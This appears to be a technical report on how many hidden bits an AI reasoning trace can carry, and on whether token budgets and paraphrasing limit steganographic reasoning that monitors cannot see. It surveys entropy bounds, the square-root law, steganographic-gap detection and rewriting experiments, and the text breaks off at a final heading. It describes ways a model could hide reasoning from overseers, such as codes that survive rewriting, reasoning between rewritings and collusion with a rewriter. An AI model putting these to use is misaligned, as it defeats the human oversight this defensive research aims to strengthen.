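# How much hidden reasoning fits in a reasoning trace of limited length

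## Why the length of a reasoning trace might limit what it hides

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes while it works towards an answer. Many AI systems write one before they answer a hard question or take an action, and developers can have a monitor (a person or a second model) read it for signs of unwanted reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider this method imperfect but worth protecting.

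A monitor sees only the apparent meaning of a reasoning trace, but a model can express the same meaning in many ways. It can choose between synonyms, list items in a different order, or start a new paragraph in a different place. In principle, it could use these choices to record the results of a second line of reasoning and read them back later. Each choice holds very little information, so a short trace can hide less than a long one. This is why a token budget, a hard cap on the length of the trace, is appealing as a safeguard.

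### What one step passes to the next

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To produce a token, the model converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. One run from the bottom of the stack to the top is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the next forward pass starts again at the bottom layer with the longer text as input. This design is called the transformer, and nearly all leading models use a version of it.

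The model also keeps a cache of activations from earlier positions, but information in it can only move up through the layers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only layers above the twentieth can read what the twentieth layer computed at an earlier token. A cached result can never go back to the bottom of the stack for more processing, and the top layer's output does not enter the cache. Only the written token goes from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next.

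Suppose a model with 60 layers has to do a computation of 200 steps, where each step needs the result of the one before and takes at least one layer. The model can do at most 60 of these steps in one pass. Reading cached activations from earlier tokens doesn't raise that limit, because information from the cache also moves only upward through the layers. To finish the computation, the model has to write something and read it back at least three times. Steps that don't depend on one another need far fewer layers, since a transformer can do a vast number of them in parallel. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the serial limit as the longest computation a model can do without a readable step in between.

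Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its trace as working memory. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think aloud, which models often show on tasks they could do without a trace. Only the necessity matters for a limit on length, because a shorter trace doesn't restrict computation that the model can do without writing. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the tokens may contain the needed information in a form that no one can understand. Hidden reasoning, if it is possible at all, depends on the information being in such a form.

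All of this applies to the standard transformer, but some newer designs differ from it. Wang and colleagues' model feeds the top-layer activations back to the bottom of the stack along with the token, which opens a second, much wider path. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's model Astra uses "recurrent depth", and that part of its reasoning is therefore not in natural language. Recurrent depth means running activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

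Whether a design counts as standard depends partly on how "standard" is defined. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens as a readable bottleneck if the model learned their meanings by imitating human-made material and its developers have not since added new kinds of output or used the tokens to represent another kind of data.

### Bits, entropy and capacity

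The toss of a fair coin yields one bit of information. A choice among eight equally suitable synonyms yields three bits, because three tosses can single out one of 2 × 2 × 2 options. In general, a choice among M equally likely options yields log₂ M bits. If a writer and a reader have agreed on a numbering of the eight synonyms, the writer can use one word to send a number from 0 to 7 in a sentence that looks ordinary to everybody else. The same formula gives the maximum information a single token can carry to the next forward pass, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens.

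Real choices are rarely so even. The measure for uneven ones is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

bits. It is highest when all the options are equally likely, and it is zero when the outcome is certain. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. If one of the eight synonyms accounts for half of all uses and the other seven share the rest equally, the choice has an entropy of 2.4 bits instead of 3. This matters to anyone who wants to write unnoticed. A text in which rare words turn up as often as common ones looks odd, so the writer has to stay close to the usual frequencies and gets fewer bits out of each choice.

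Capacity is the most information that a channel can carry. Shannon gives the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each worth five bits. At n symbols a second, its capacity is 5n bits a second, even if the sender uses less. English text uses much less, because Shannon estimated that the language is roughly half redundant, meaning that its structure determines about half of what people write and they choose the rest. For a trace of limited length, it is more useful to define capacity as a total, the largest number of hidden bits that the whole trace can carry reliably under stated conditions. The carrying rate is the number of hidden bits per token or per kilobyte of text.

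### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described the standard scenario for secret writing under supervision in 1983. Two accomplices in widely separated cells may exchange messages, but only through trustees who work for the warden, and only if the warden can read everything. The warden allows this because he hopes to deceive them with a forged or altered message. They accept because they want to plan an escape. They must write letters that satisfy the warden and also carry a second message he does not notice. This practice is called steganography, and the innocent-looking letter is called the cover text.

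A warden can alter messages as well as read them. American postal censors in the Second World War rephrased telegrams in case the wording was a signal. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" Similarly, a second, trusted language model can paraphrase a reasoning trace so that arbitrary choices of wording are lost.

In a reasoning trace, the monitor is the warden and a single model is both prisoners, with its earlier forward passes writing the hidden messages and its later ones reading them. Because all the passes share the same weights, they don't need to exchange a codebook, though training must somehow have produced a code. The model's task is harder in one respect. The prisoners can decide what to say before they write, but a model that reasons in secret has to work out each part of its plan as it writes, using what it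 hid in one sentence to compute what to hide in the next.

### Hidden reasoning and its neighbours

Hidden messaging means writing an already known value into cover text. For example, a prompt might contain a list of numbers and a question about gardening. The model might answer the question in a way that lets an informed reader recover the numbers, but it doesn't use them to compute anything.

Hidden reasoning is step-by-step computation whose intermediate results the model stores in innocent-looking text and later reads back. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained a model to do this on a small task. Each user gave a birth year and said whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. The model had to infer whether the user was liberal or conservative and give the political answer the user would welcome.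 It worked out the election year, stored it by opening its reply with one of 18 bland sentences that each stood for a year, and then used it to choose its answer. A choice among 18 sentences can store at most 4.2 bits.

A model may work through a problem in strings of words that have no apparent meaning, without disguising them as text about another topic. A monitor cannot follow this openly encoded reasoning, but it can easily detect that the text is abnormal and raise an alarm for that reason alone.

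In other cases, the text contains no hidden message. If a model is given a short list of numbers and immediately replies that their sum is odd, it added them in its activations, without writing any intermediate steps as tokens. This is called latent computation. In an unfaithful explanation, the model picks the answer the user will probably like, then writes a derivation that had no part in the choice. The derivation misleads readers who take it at face value, even though its wording encodes nothing.

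Papers use these names inconsistently, especially "encoded reasoning". Roger and Greenblatt use it for what this report calls hidden reasoning. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, use it for the illegible but undisguised kind, and point out that Skaf and colleagues had called that same kind "steganographic". *NEST*, a study of 34 models, reserves "steganographic" for secret reasoning inside innocuous text. In the taxonomy *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, "encoded reasoning" covers steganography as well as drift into unfamiliar language, while "hidden reasoning" is broader and also includes latent computation. Schulz and colleagues found that models learn the undisguised kind far more readily than the disguised kind, so "models easily learn encoded reasoning" can be true under one paper's definition and false under another's.

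### Budgets and penalties

Developers can shorten traces with a token budget or a length penalty, but only a budget caps n, the number of tokens available for hiding anything. Under a budget of 500 tokens, no trace exceeds 500 tokens. A length penalty reduces the model's reward during training, by more for longer traces. It may bring the average down to 500 tokens, but the model can still write 5,000 on a hard problem, which is presumably where hidden reasoning is most worrying.

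A length penalty also changes the model, because it rewards any habit that gets the same result in fewer tokens, including unwelcome ones. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important reasoning steps in its trace. Roger and Greenblatt list excessive length among the reasons why training may penalise an intermediate step, and so give the model an incentive to encode that step instead. Sheffield and colleagues treat even aggressive length penalties as ordinary training, which does not change their measure of depth, but they accept that such training could make traces illegible in practice. A penalty could therefore reduce the number of tokens while increasing the number of hidden bits in each. A cap that developers impose only when the model is in use does not change the weights. If they impose it throughout training, it acts partly as a penalty, because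 the model again has an incentive to fit more information into fewer tokens.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a token budget as a defence against hidden reasoning has five parts:

1. A long hidden computation must store its intermediate results in tokens.
2. A trace of n tokens carries a bounded number of hidden bits.
3. The computation that overseers fear needs more hidden bits than that.
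4. The model cannot get round the bound by other means.
5. The budget leaves enough room for honest work.

If all five hold, a cap of n tokens rules out the feared computation and keeps the model useful. Roger and Greenblatt similarly argue that a model cannot carry out a long secret computation if little enough hidden information survives rewriting in each stretch of text. They aim to reduce the hidden information per stretch, whereas a cap reduces the amount of text.

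The second, third and fifth premises must all hold for the same token cap n. Let r be the carrying rate in hidden bits per token, B the number of hidden bits that the feared computation needs, and m the number of tokens that honest work takes. Then n must be at least m, and n × r must be less than B. Both conditions can be met only if m × r is less than B, which means that a trace just long enough for the honest work must be too short to hold the hidden computation.

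Whether a length cap can block hidden computation without cutting off honest work depends on how many hidden bits each token carries. Suppose honest work takes 800 tokens and the computation we want to prevent needs 200 hidden bits. If each token carries a tenth of a bit, any cap from 800 to just under 2,000 tokens allows the first and blocks the second. At one bit per token, the cap would have to be below 200 tokens, which is too short for the honest work.

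## How many hidden bits a trace of n tokens can carry

The simplest limit comes from counting. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ different traces of n tokens, so a reader can learn at most

n × log₂ V

bits from seeing one of them. For a vocabulary of 200,000 this is 17.6 bits per token, or about 8,800 bits in a trace of 500 tokens. No code can exceed this limit, because nobody can tell apart two messages that produce the same text. But a trace that came close to it would look like words drawn at random from a dictionary, and any monitor would notice. A tighter limit follows from the requirement that the text look innocent.

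### Matching innocent text exactly

Christian Cachin, a cryptographer at IBM, turned "looking innocent" into a mathematical condition. Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a hypothesis test. The warden sees a text and has to decide whether it comes from P_C, the distribution of innocent cover texts, or from P_S, the distribution of texts with something hidden in them. The measure of security is the relative entropy between the two,

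D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. If D is zero, the distributions are identical and the scheme is perfectly secure, because no test can do better than guessing, however much computing power the warden has. A small positive D still limits every possible warden. For example, a warden who never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the texts with hidden messages. That is 93% of them if D is 0.1 bits, but only 3% if D is 5 bits.

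Perfect security puts a ceiling on the hidden bits. Call the hidden message M and the finished text S. The information that the text gives about the message is

I(M; S) = H(S) − H(S | M),

which is the entropy of the text minus the randomness that remains once the message is fixed. The second term cannot be negative, so the hidden information is at most H(S). Since S has to have exactly the distribution of innocent text, H(S) is simply the entropy of innocent text, which splits into a sum over tokens:

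hidden bits ≤ H(x₁) + H(x₂ | x₁) + … + H(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Each term is the entropy of the next token given the prompt and everything written so far. A secret key shared by writer and reader does not raise the limit.

A shared key lets a hidden message carry as many bits, on average, as the entropy of the text. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick each token. An encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, so it can replace these numbers without changing the distribution of the text. A reader with the same model and key can retrace the choices and recover the message. A token of probability p encodes log₂(1/p) bits of the message, and the average of that quantity is the entropy. More generally, *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) proves that an encoding is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from a coupling, a joint distribution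 of messages and texts that preserves the distribution of each. The coupling with the lowest joint entropy carries the most information, because it leaves the least randomness in the text once the message is chosen.

Working schemes can now use nearly all of the available entropy. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports hiding 5.93 bits per token in text from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This was 99.98% of the available entropy, with zero divergence. A 128-bit message took about 22 tokens. Three people who tried to pick out the texts with hidden messages were right 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

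The ceiling is a little lower if the reader sees only the visible text, because one string can correspond to several token sequences. "Mistrust", for example, can be one token or two. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies this ambiguity. A model that rereads its own trace receives the tokens themselves, so the higher ceiling applies to it.

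### The entropy of reasoning traces

GPT-2's output could vary a lot in those experiments, because the model was continuing snippets of web text and could use any token in its vocabulary. Reasoning traces are far more predictable. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 at only 20%. These figures are presumably in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. If so, four in five tokens carry less than one bit each, though the average over all tokens is still at least about 0.2 bits.

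The entropy is also spread very unevenly. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the most predictable 60% of tokens contribute almost nothing to the total. Most of the entropy is at words such as "wait", "however" and "thus", where the model could continue in several directions, while word endings and parts of formulas have hardly any. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates three choices that a single entropy figure combines: whether to use a connecting phrase, which phrase to use, and what content to write. In one of its examples, the position with higher entropy had one-sixteenth as much uncertainty about content as the position with lower entropy.

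All three choices are equally good for hiding information. The capacity of a trace therefore depends more on its number of open choices than on its number of tokens. Shortening a trace removes few hidden bits if the model stops copying out formulas, but many if it stops reconsidering its approach.

Training also changes these figures. Developers usually teach models to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This rewards successful traces, which makes the model more likely to repeat their wording. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that a mathematics model's entropy fell rapidly during this kind of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the entropy of an agent that searches for information fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps, or from 0.27 to 0.10 bits per token if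 the original figures are in nats.

| Distribution the text has to match | Bits per token | Ceiling at 500 tokens | Ceiling at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (200,000-token vocabulary) | 17.6 | 8,800 | 35,200 |
| GPT-2 continuing web text | 5.93 | 2,965 | 11,860 |
| Search agent before training | 0.27 | 136 | 542 |
| Search agent after 250 steps | 0.10 | 50 | 202 |

The differences between the rows are large enough to decide whether a cap works. In the earlier example of 800 tokens of honest work and a 200-bit hidden computation, a cap works only if the carrying rate is below a quarter of a bit per token. The search agent began just above that rate and ended well below it. But training doesn't have to lead to low entropy. Jin and colleagues also trained a version whose entropy they held near its original level, and it did better on AIME problems than the version whose entropy collapsed.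 Developers who keep entropy high to improve performance also leave more room for hidden bits.

### Imperfect imitation and the square-root law

Perfect security requires the writer to know the distribution of innocent text exactly. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) think it unlikely that anyone will achieve this for complex covers such as digital media. If the imitation is slightly off, each hidden bit gives the warden a little more evidence, and the amount the writer can safely hide grows only with the square root of the length of the text.

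For example, suppose a text has 400 places where the writer can choose between two phrasings, and innocent writers choose the first phrasing 30% of the time. A careless prisoner hides one bit in each place he uses, so he chooses the first phrasing half the time there. The warden counts how often the first phrasing occurs. In innocent texts the count averages 120, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 9. Each place the prisoner uses raises the expected count by 0.2, so he can use about 46 places before the rise exceeds one standard deviation. In a text a quarter as long, with 100 such places, the standard deviation is about 4.6, so he can use about 23 places and hide half as many bits.

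A prisoner who knows the 30% figure can match it exactly while using every place where he has a choice. Each choice then carries 0.88 bits, the entropy of a 30–70 split.

| | Hidden bits in 400 choices | Hidden bits in 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect imitation (square root) | 46 | 23 |
| Perfect imitation (linear) | 353 | 88 |

The careless prisoner can hide much less, but shortening his letters is also less effective against him. The warden would have to cut the text to a hundredth of its length to reduce his 46 hidden bits to about 5. Most of the protection against him comes from the warden's statistical tests.

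Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, sets out the general proof for a cover of n independent random bits. If the message affects a fraction m/n of the places, each place adds an amount roughly proportional to (m/n)² to D, for a total proportional to m²/n. To keep D constant, m can grow only as fast as √n. The warden can eventually detect the message as accurately as he likes if m grows faster than that, while every detector eventually becomes almost useless if m grows more slowly. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) adapts earlier results about collections of covers to a single cover, the relevant case for one reasoning trace, and tests the adaptation on three real steganographic methods.

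Papers disagree about how widely the law applies. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) presents it as valid for all methods of hiding and detection. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because other reasonable models allow hidden messages that grow in proportion to n. The disagreement is mainly about which models are realistic. Even where the law holds, the safe payload can be larger by a factor of log n in a noiseless text, because the positions of the changes can carry information as well as the changes themselves. There are about 2⁷⁸ ways to choose 10 places out of 1,000, so the positions of 10 changes could in principle carry about 78 bits.

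A language model is closer to the careful prisoner than to someone who alters a photograph. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a writer who controls the cover text can break the square-root law and hide a number of bits proportional to n. A model writes its entire cover text and was trained to reproduce the distribution of ordinary text. It might still imitate an innocent trace badly, since hiding information could disturb its writing in ways it does not correct. But the square-root law would protect an overseer only if the monitor knew the innocent frequencies well enough to detect the disturbance. It is safer to assume that the number of hidden bits grows linearly with n, so a trace a quarter as long can carry a quarter as many.

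### The length of the trace as a signal

The length of a trace can also carry information. Under a budget of N tokens, the model can stop at any of N points, and this choice carries at most log₂ N bits. For 500 tokens that is 9 bits, about twice what Roger and Greenblatt's model needed to store an election year. The decision to stop is a token, so the entropy sum above already includes these bits. They are worth counting separately if a second model rewrites the wording but keeps the length roughly the same.

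Cutting the budget from 2,000 tokens to 500 removes only two bits from what the trace's length can carry. The main weakness of this channel is that the model can read the total length only after finishing the trace, so it can use the length for its final answer but not for any earlier step. To avoid notice, the model must also keep to plausible lengths. If any length from 400 to 500 tokens would be equally normal, the length can carry fewer than 7 bits.

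### No reference distribution

The entropy bound and the square-root law both assume a known distribution of innocent text. Nobody has one for a trained model's reasoning traces. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that trying to construct one is circular, because to collect innocent traces, researchers would first have to know which traces contain hidden reasoning, which is what they want to find out. Traces from another model are a poor substitute because normal reasoning differs between models and training methods. Traces from an earlier version of the same model may be no better, since the search agent lost more than half its entropy in 250 steps.

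Measuring the entropy of the suspect model itself can underestimate how much information its trace could hide. Suppose a model hides an intermediate result by choosing one of eight synonyms. On any given prompt it puts nearly all its probability on the synonym that stands for the result, so the measured entropy at that token is close to zero. But across prompts with different results, that token can carry up to three bits. Measurements on single prompts approximate H(S | M) in the formula above, whereas the bound requires H(S). The low figures for reasoning models are therefore upper bounds only if those models are not already hiding something.

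Many researchers instead ask another model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues object that this method can miss a well-hidden message, which looks normal, and can flag strange wording that is a harmless by-product of training. They cite a trace from OpenAI's o3 whose odd wording could be either a hidden message or such a by-product.

### Results that follow from the prompt

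Shannon's theory has a further problem when applied to hidden reasoning. In the prisoners' story, the reader does not know the message, but an intermediate result in a reasoning trace usually follows from the prompt. Suppose the 60-layer model with 200 dependent steps writes down the result of step 60. Anyone with the prompt and enough time can calculate that result, so its entropy given the prompt is zero. The trace therefore gives zero bits of Shannon information about the result, even if it states the result in plain English.

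The model still needs to read it, because one forward pass cannot redo the 60 steps and also do the next 60. Shannon's measure doesn't account for this because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which would not need a trace.

### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues build on V-information, a measure by Xu and colleagues (2020) of the information that a limited reader can use. Let X be the input, Y the quantity to predict and Z the additional text, here the trace. Let V now stand for a family of decoders, meaning all the ways in which a certain kind of reader can turn what it sees into a prediction. The family must include decoders that ignore Z. The reader's remaining uncertainty is

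H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ d[X](Y) over all decoders d in V,

where d[X](Y) is the probability that the decoder gives to the true answer. The usable information in the trace is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z).

Suppose Y is whether the result of the 200-step calculation is odd or even. A reader who cannot do the calculation assigns each answer a probability of one half, so it has one bit of uncertainty. If the trace contains the answer in a form the reader can understand, it removes that uncertainty and supplies one usable bit. If the answer is in a code the reader does not know, the trace supplies no usable bits. In both cases, the trace carries zero Shannon information about Y given the prompt.

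Anwar and colleagues then replace the logarithm with any measure of success that an overseer cares about, such as the share of correct answers, partly because comparisons of log-probabilities between different language models are unreliable. Their generalised V-information is the best average success a reader can achieve with the trace, minus the best it can achieve without the trace.

To find hidden content, they compare two readers. The Receiver is the model under suspicion, and the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both get the same task and the same trace, and both must answer at once, without reasoning in writing. If I_rec and I_sen are the gains that each gets from the trace, then

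steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen,

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

The normalised gap is zero if the trace helps both equally and one if it helps only the Receiver. It is meaningful only when the Receiver gains something from the trace. The calculation uses no reference distribution, and an intermediate result counts as information even though it follows from the prompt.

The main experiments tested whether the gap rises as the hidden content becomes harder for the Sentinel to read. In one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote traces for school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and a coin-tracking task. The Receiver got the original traces, and the Sentinel got copies with some or all of the words enciphered by a simple letter cipher. With the same model in both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 for plain text to 1 for fully enciphered text. In another experiment, the researchers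 trained models to track the coin using codewords, such as "Sun" for heads. The trace raised the Receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points but raised the accuracy of a Sentinel trained on the same task without codewords by only about 4, a gap of 0.92. The gap was 0.29 against a Sentinel that could decode half of the codewords.

The method must also not flag text that encodes something openly. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, and in the training data nationality decided the outcome. An ordinary model and the trained one both predicted the decision from the tone correctly about 88% of the time, and the gap was not positive.

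These experiments show that the gap measures a difference in what two readers can use. They provide much less evidence about hidden reasoning in the strict sense, because enciphered words are conspicuous. Most monitors would detect something odd in a coin-tracking trace full of suns and moons. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" interchangeably, and their definition doesn't require the text to look ordinary.

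The gap also depends on the task the overseer chooses, and an overseer who chooses the wrong one will miss the code. When the cipher left numbers unchanged, the Sentinel could still solve the mathematics problems, so the gap on that task was close to zero. On the same traces, the gap was large when the task was to find remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. A Receiver that knows about the audit could also pretend to gain nothing from its trace, although Anwar and colleagues argue that completely ignoring its own reasoning would look suspicious. A weak Sentinel can produce a gap even when there is no code, because it does not understand the trace.

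### What counting still rules out

An overseer cannot tell from a steganographic gap in accuracy how many hidden bits produced it. Anwar and colleagues note that a single bit can produce a large gap if a decision depends on it, while a long hidden message about something irrelevant may produce none. The gap is therefore useful for detection but unsuitable for setting a token budget. To set a budget, an overseer still needs to count the different versions of a trace that the model could write.

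Counting survives both difficulties if the calculation concerns success at a task instead of Shannon information. Suppose the visible content of a trace leaves room for K versions that the model's later forward passes can tell apart, and that with the right version the model succeeds with probability s. Now remove the hidden content and let the model pick one of the K versions at random. It picks the right one with probability 1/K, so it succeeds with probability at least s/K. The hidden content can therefore multiply the chance of success by at most K. If the best the model can do without it is a success rate of g, the trace must contain at least

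log₂ (s / g)

hidden bits. This argument needs no distribution of innocent traces, and it works whether or not the hidden value follows from the prompt. It requires only that the model can guess.

For example, a model needs about 20 hidden bits to raise its chance of success from one in a million to 90%. If a budget and a strict monitor together allow only 10, the chance stays below 0.11%. The same formula is much less reassuring for a yes-or-no question, where one bit is enough to go from a coin toss to certainty. But a long computation with a yes-or-no answer may still need many more hidden bits, because the model also has to store intermediate results.

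## Measured carrying rates, and shortening compared with rewriting

The entropy of an unaltered text limits how much it can hide. An overseer can lower the carrying rate further by having a trusted model paraphrase the trace. The amount of hidden information that survives depends on both the code and the paraphrasing model, so we can't determine it from theory alone. Roger and Greenblatt devised a way to measure it in the 2023 paper in which they trained a model to hide an election year.

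### Measuring with random bits

Hidden reasoning was hard to study directly in the models of 2023, so Roger and Greenblatt built the strongest codes they could and measured how much of the encoded information survived rewriting. In each trial, an encoder received a question and a random string of n bits, and wrote an answer that encoded the string. The trusted model then rewrote the answer, and a decoder that knew the code tried to recover the string from the rewritten answer. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers before and after rewriting. Quality mattered because training would presumably eliminate a code that made answers noticeably worse, and nobody would want a rewriter that made them noticeably worse.

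Unlike most intermediate results, a random n-bit string cannot be worked out from the prompt, so it has n bits of entropy and the ordinary definition of capacity applies.

Let f be the share of trials in which the decoder recovers the whole string. The estimate assumes that in all other trials the rewriting has scrambled the message completely, so that each of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong strings is equally likely. The capacity is then n minus the uncertainty that remains once the decoder has given its answer:

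C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

Suppose the strings have 6 bits and the decoder gets half of them right. The second term is 0.5 and the third is 0.5 × log₂ 126, or about 3.5, so the capacity is about 2 bits. This is one bit less than half of 6 because the reader doesn't know which of the decoded strings are right. For long strings this loss hardly matters, and C is close to f × n. If the decoder only guesses at 6-bit strings, f is 1/64 and C is zero.

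The formula counts partly correct strings as failures. Two of the codes used strings of 30 bits, written as six characters worth 5 bits each. If a decoder always got exactly one character wrong, f would be zero and C practically zero, even though the decoder would have recovered more than 22 bits of information. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that this makes their estimate too low, but report that two other ways of estimating capacity did not change their results much.

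### What survived rewriting

The questions were 256 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and 254 algebra problems from AQUA-RAT, which the models answered with written-out reasoning. In most experiments GPT-4 wrote the answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote them. The rewriter was the weaker model because an overseer can trust only a rewriter that cannot read the code and pass it on. Two codes needed access to token probabilities, so Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model, wrote the answers for those two.

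Some codes carried several bits per answer before rewriting, with no noticeable loss of quality. After rewriting, nearly all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer, or roughly 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the codes that damaged the answers most still carried more than 1 bit. One of these put most of the message into invented names and acronyms, which a rewriter tends to keep because they might be real. A model that scored answers for suspiciousness detected this code, but a subtler version escaped detection and still carried an average of 2 bits after rewriting.

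On the algebra problems, the rewritten answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the rewriter was not simply solving the problems from scratch. On the open-ended instructions, rewriting lowered the quality scores by 8%. Rewriting added about 5% to the cost of an answer at October 2023 prices and about 50% to the waiting time.

Roger and Greenblatt give reasons why their figure may be too high. Their codes were computer programs that could run many steps in sequence and call language models any number of times. The encoder and decoder could share a code and keys in advance, and people had spent a long time improving the codes. A model that must invent a code during training and use it while writing has none of these advantages.

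The figure may also be too low. A model that has gone through long reinforcement learning might find codes that rely on an understanding of language that people can't easily elicit from it. The gap in ability between the writer and the best trustworthy rewriter may also grow. A weak rewriter might flag the order of two function calls as a possible message but be unable to tell whether swapping them is safe. It might also understand an unusual example in an explanation but fail to come up with a different one that works. A copy of the suspect model would be a stronger rewriter, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that it may collude with the original instead of removing its code.

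### How much shortening would achieve the same

The surviving 3 bits per kilobyte are easier to judge against the ceiling for unaltered text. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy and length of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, and dividing the entropy by the length gives that ceiling.

| Questions | Entropy of an answer | Length of an answer | Ceiling per kilobyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 783 bits | 1,274 bytes | 615 bits |
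| Algebra problems | 521 bits | 807 bytes | 646 bits |

The ceiling is a little over 0.6 bits per byte, about 200 times the rate left after rewriting. A token budget alone would therefore have to make the text about 200 times shorter to reduce the hidden bits as much. A 1,274-byte answer would shrink to about six bytes, the length of one short word.

This comparison sets a theoretical maximum for unaltered text against the best that particular codes achieved after rewriting, so part of the difference could come from weak codes. Research on watermarks suggests that most of the difference would remain with better codes. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that codes for unaltered text can carry almost as many bits as the text has entropy, but codes built to survive changes carry about one bit for every 128 bits of entropy.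 At that rate, an answer with 783 bits of entropy could carry about 6 bits that survive changes. This is more than the 2 bits that Roger and Greenblatt found, but still less than a hundredth of the maximum for unaltered text.

A trace of length n with a carrying rate of r holds n × r hidden bits. Shortening reduces n and rewriting reduces r, so a budget that divides n by 4 and a rewriter that divides r by 200 together divide the total by 800. The figures below are for a trace of 20 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 tokens.

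| | Trace of 20 kilobytes | Trace of 5 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|
| Without rewriting (615 bits per kilobyte) | 12,300 bits | 3,075 bits |
| With rewriting (3 bits per kilobyte) | 60 bits | 15 bits |

If a hidden computation needed 50 bits, neither measure would block it alone, but both together would.

The low rate applies only to text that the model rereads after the rewriter has replaced it. Until then, the model reads its own words and can use the full rate. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model could do a lot of hidden reasoning between two rewritings and then state the result plainly. Rewriting would preserve the result and destroy the intermediate steps, which the model no longer needs. Rewriting a trace only after it is complete would therefore not limit the hidden reasoning in it.

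An overseer who uses rewriting therefore still needs to limit the length of each stretch between rewritings, as well as the length of the whole trace. At 615 hidden bits per kilobyte, keeping each stretch below 200 hidden bits would require rewriting every 325 bytes, or about every 80 tokens. A rewriter has less text to work with in such short stretches, and the model has to stop and wait for it each time.

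The multiplication is exact only if shortening a trace leaves its carrying rate unchanged. *PEAR* (2025) reports that shorter reasoning traces tend to have lower entropy per token, especially among models of the same series. If a length budget also lowered entropy per token, it would remove more hidden bits than the table shows. But the reported correlation doesn't prove that forcing a model to be brief lowers its entropy per token.

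In other cases a trace loses tokens without losing hidden bits. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, gave models single tokens for frequent phrases such as "Let's check". This shortened their reasoning traces by 8.1% on average and left them fully readable. The models still had the same choices of wording, so the hidden bits per trace should stay about the same while the rate per token rises by about 9%. Setting the budget in bytes of text instead of tokens would avoid this loophole.

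### Newer rates

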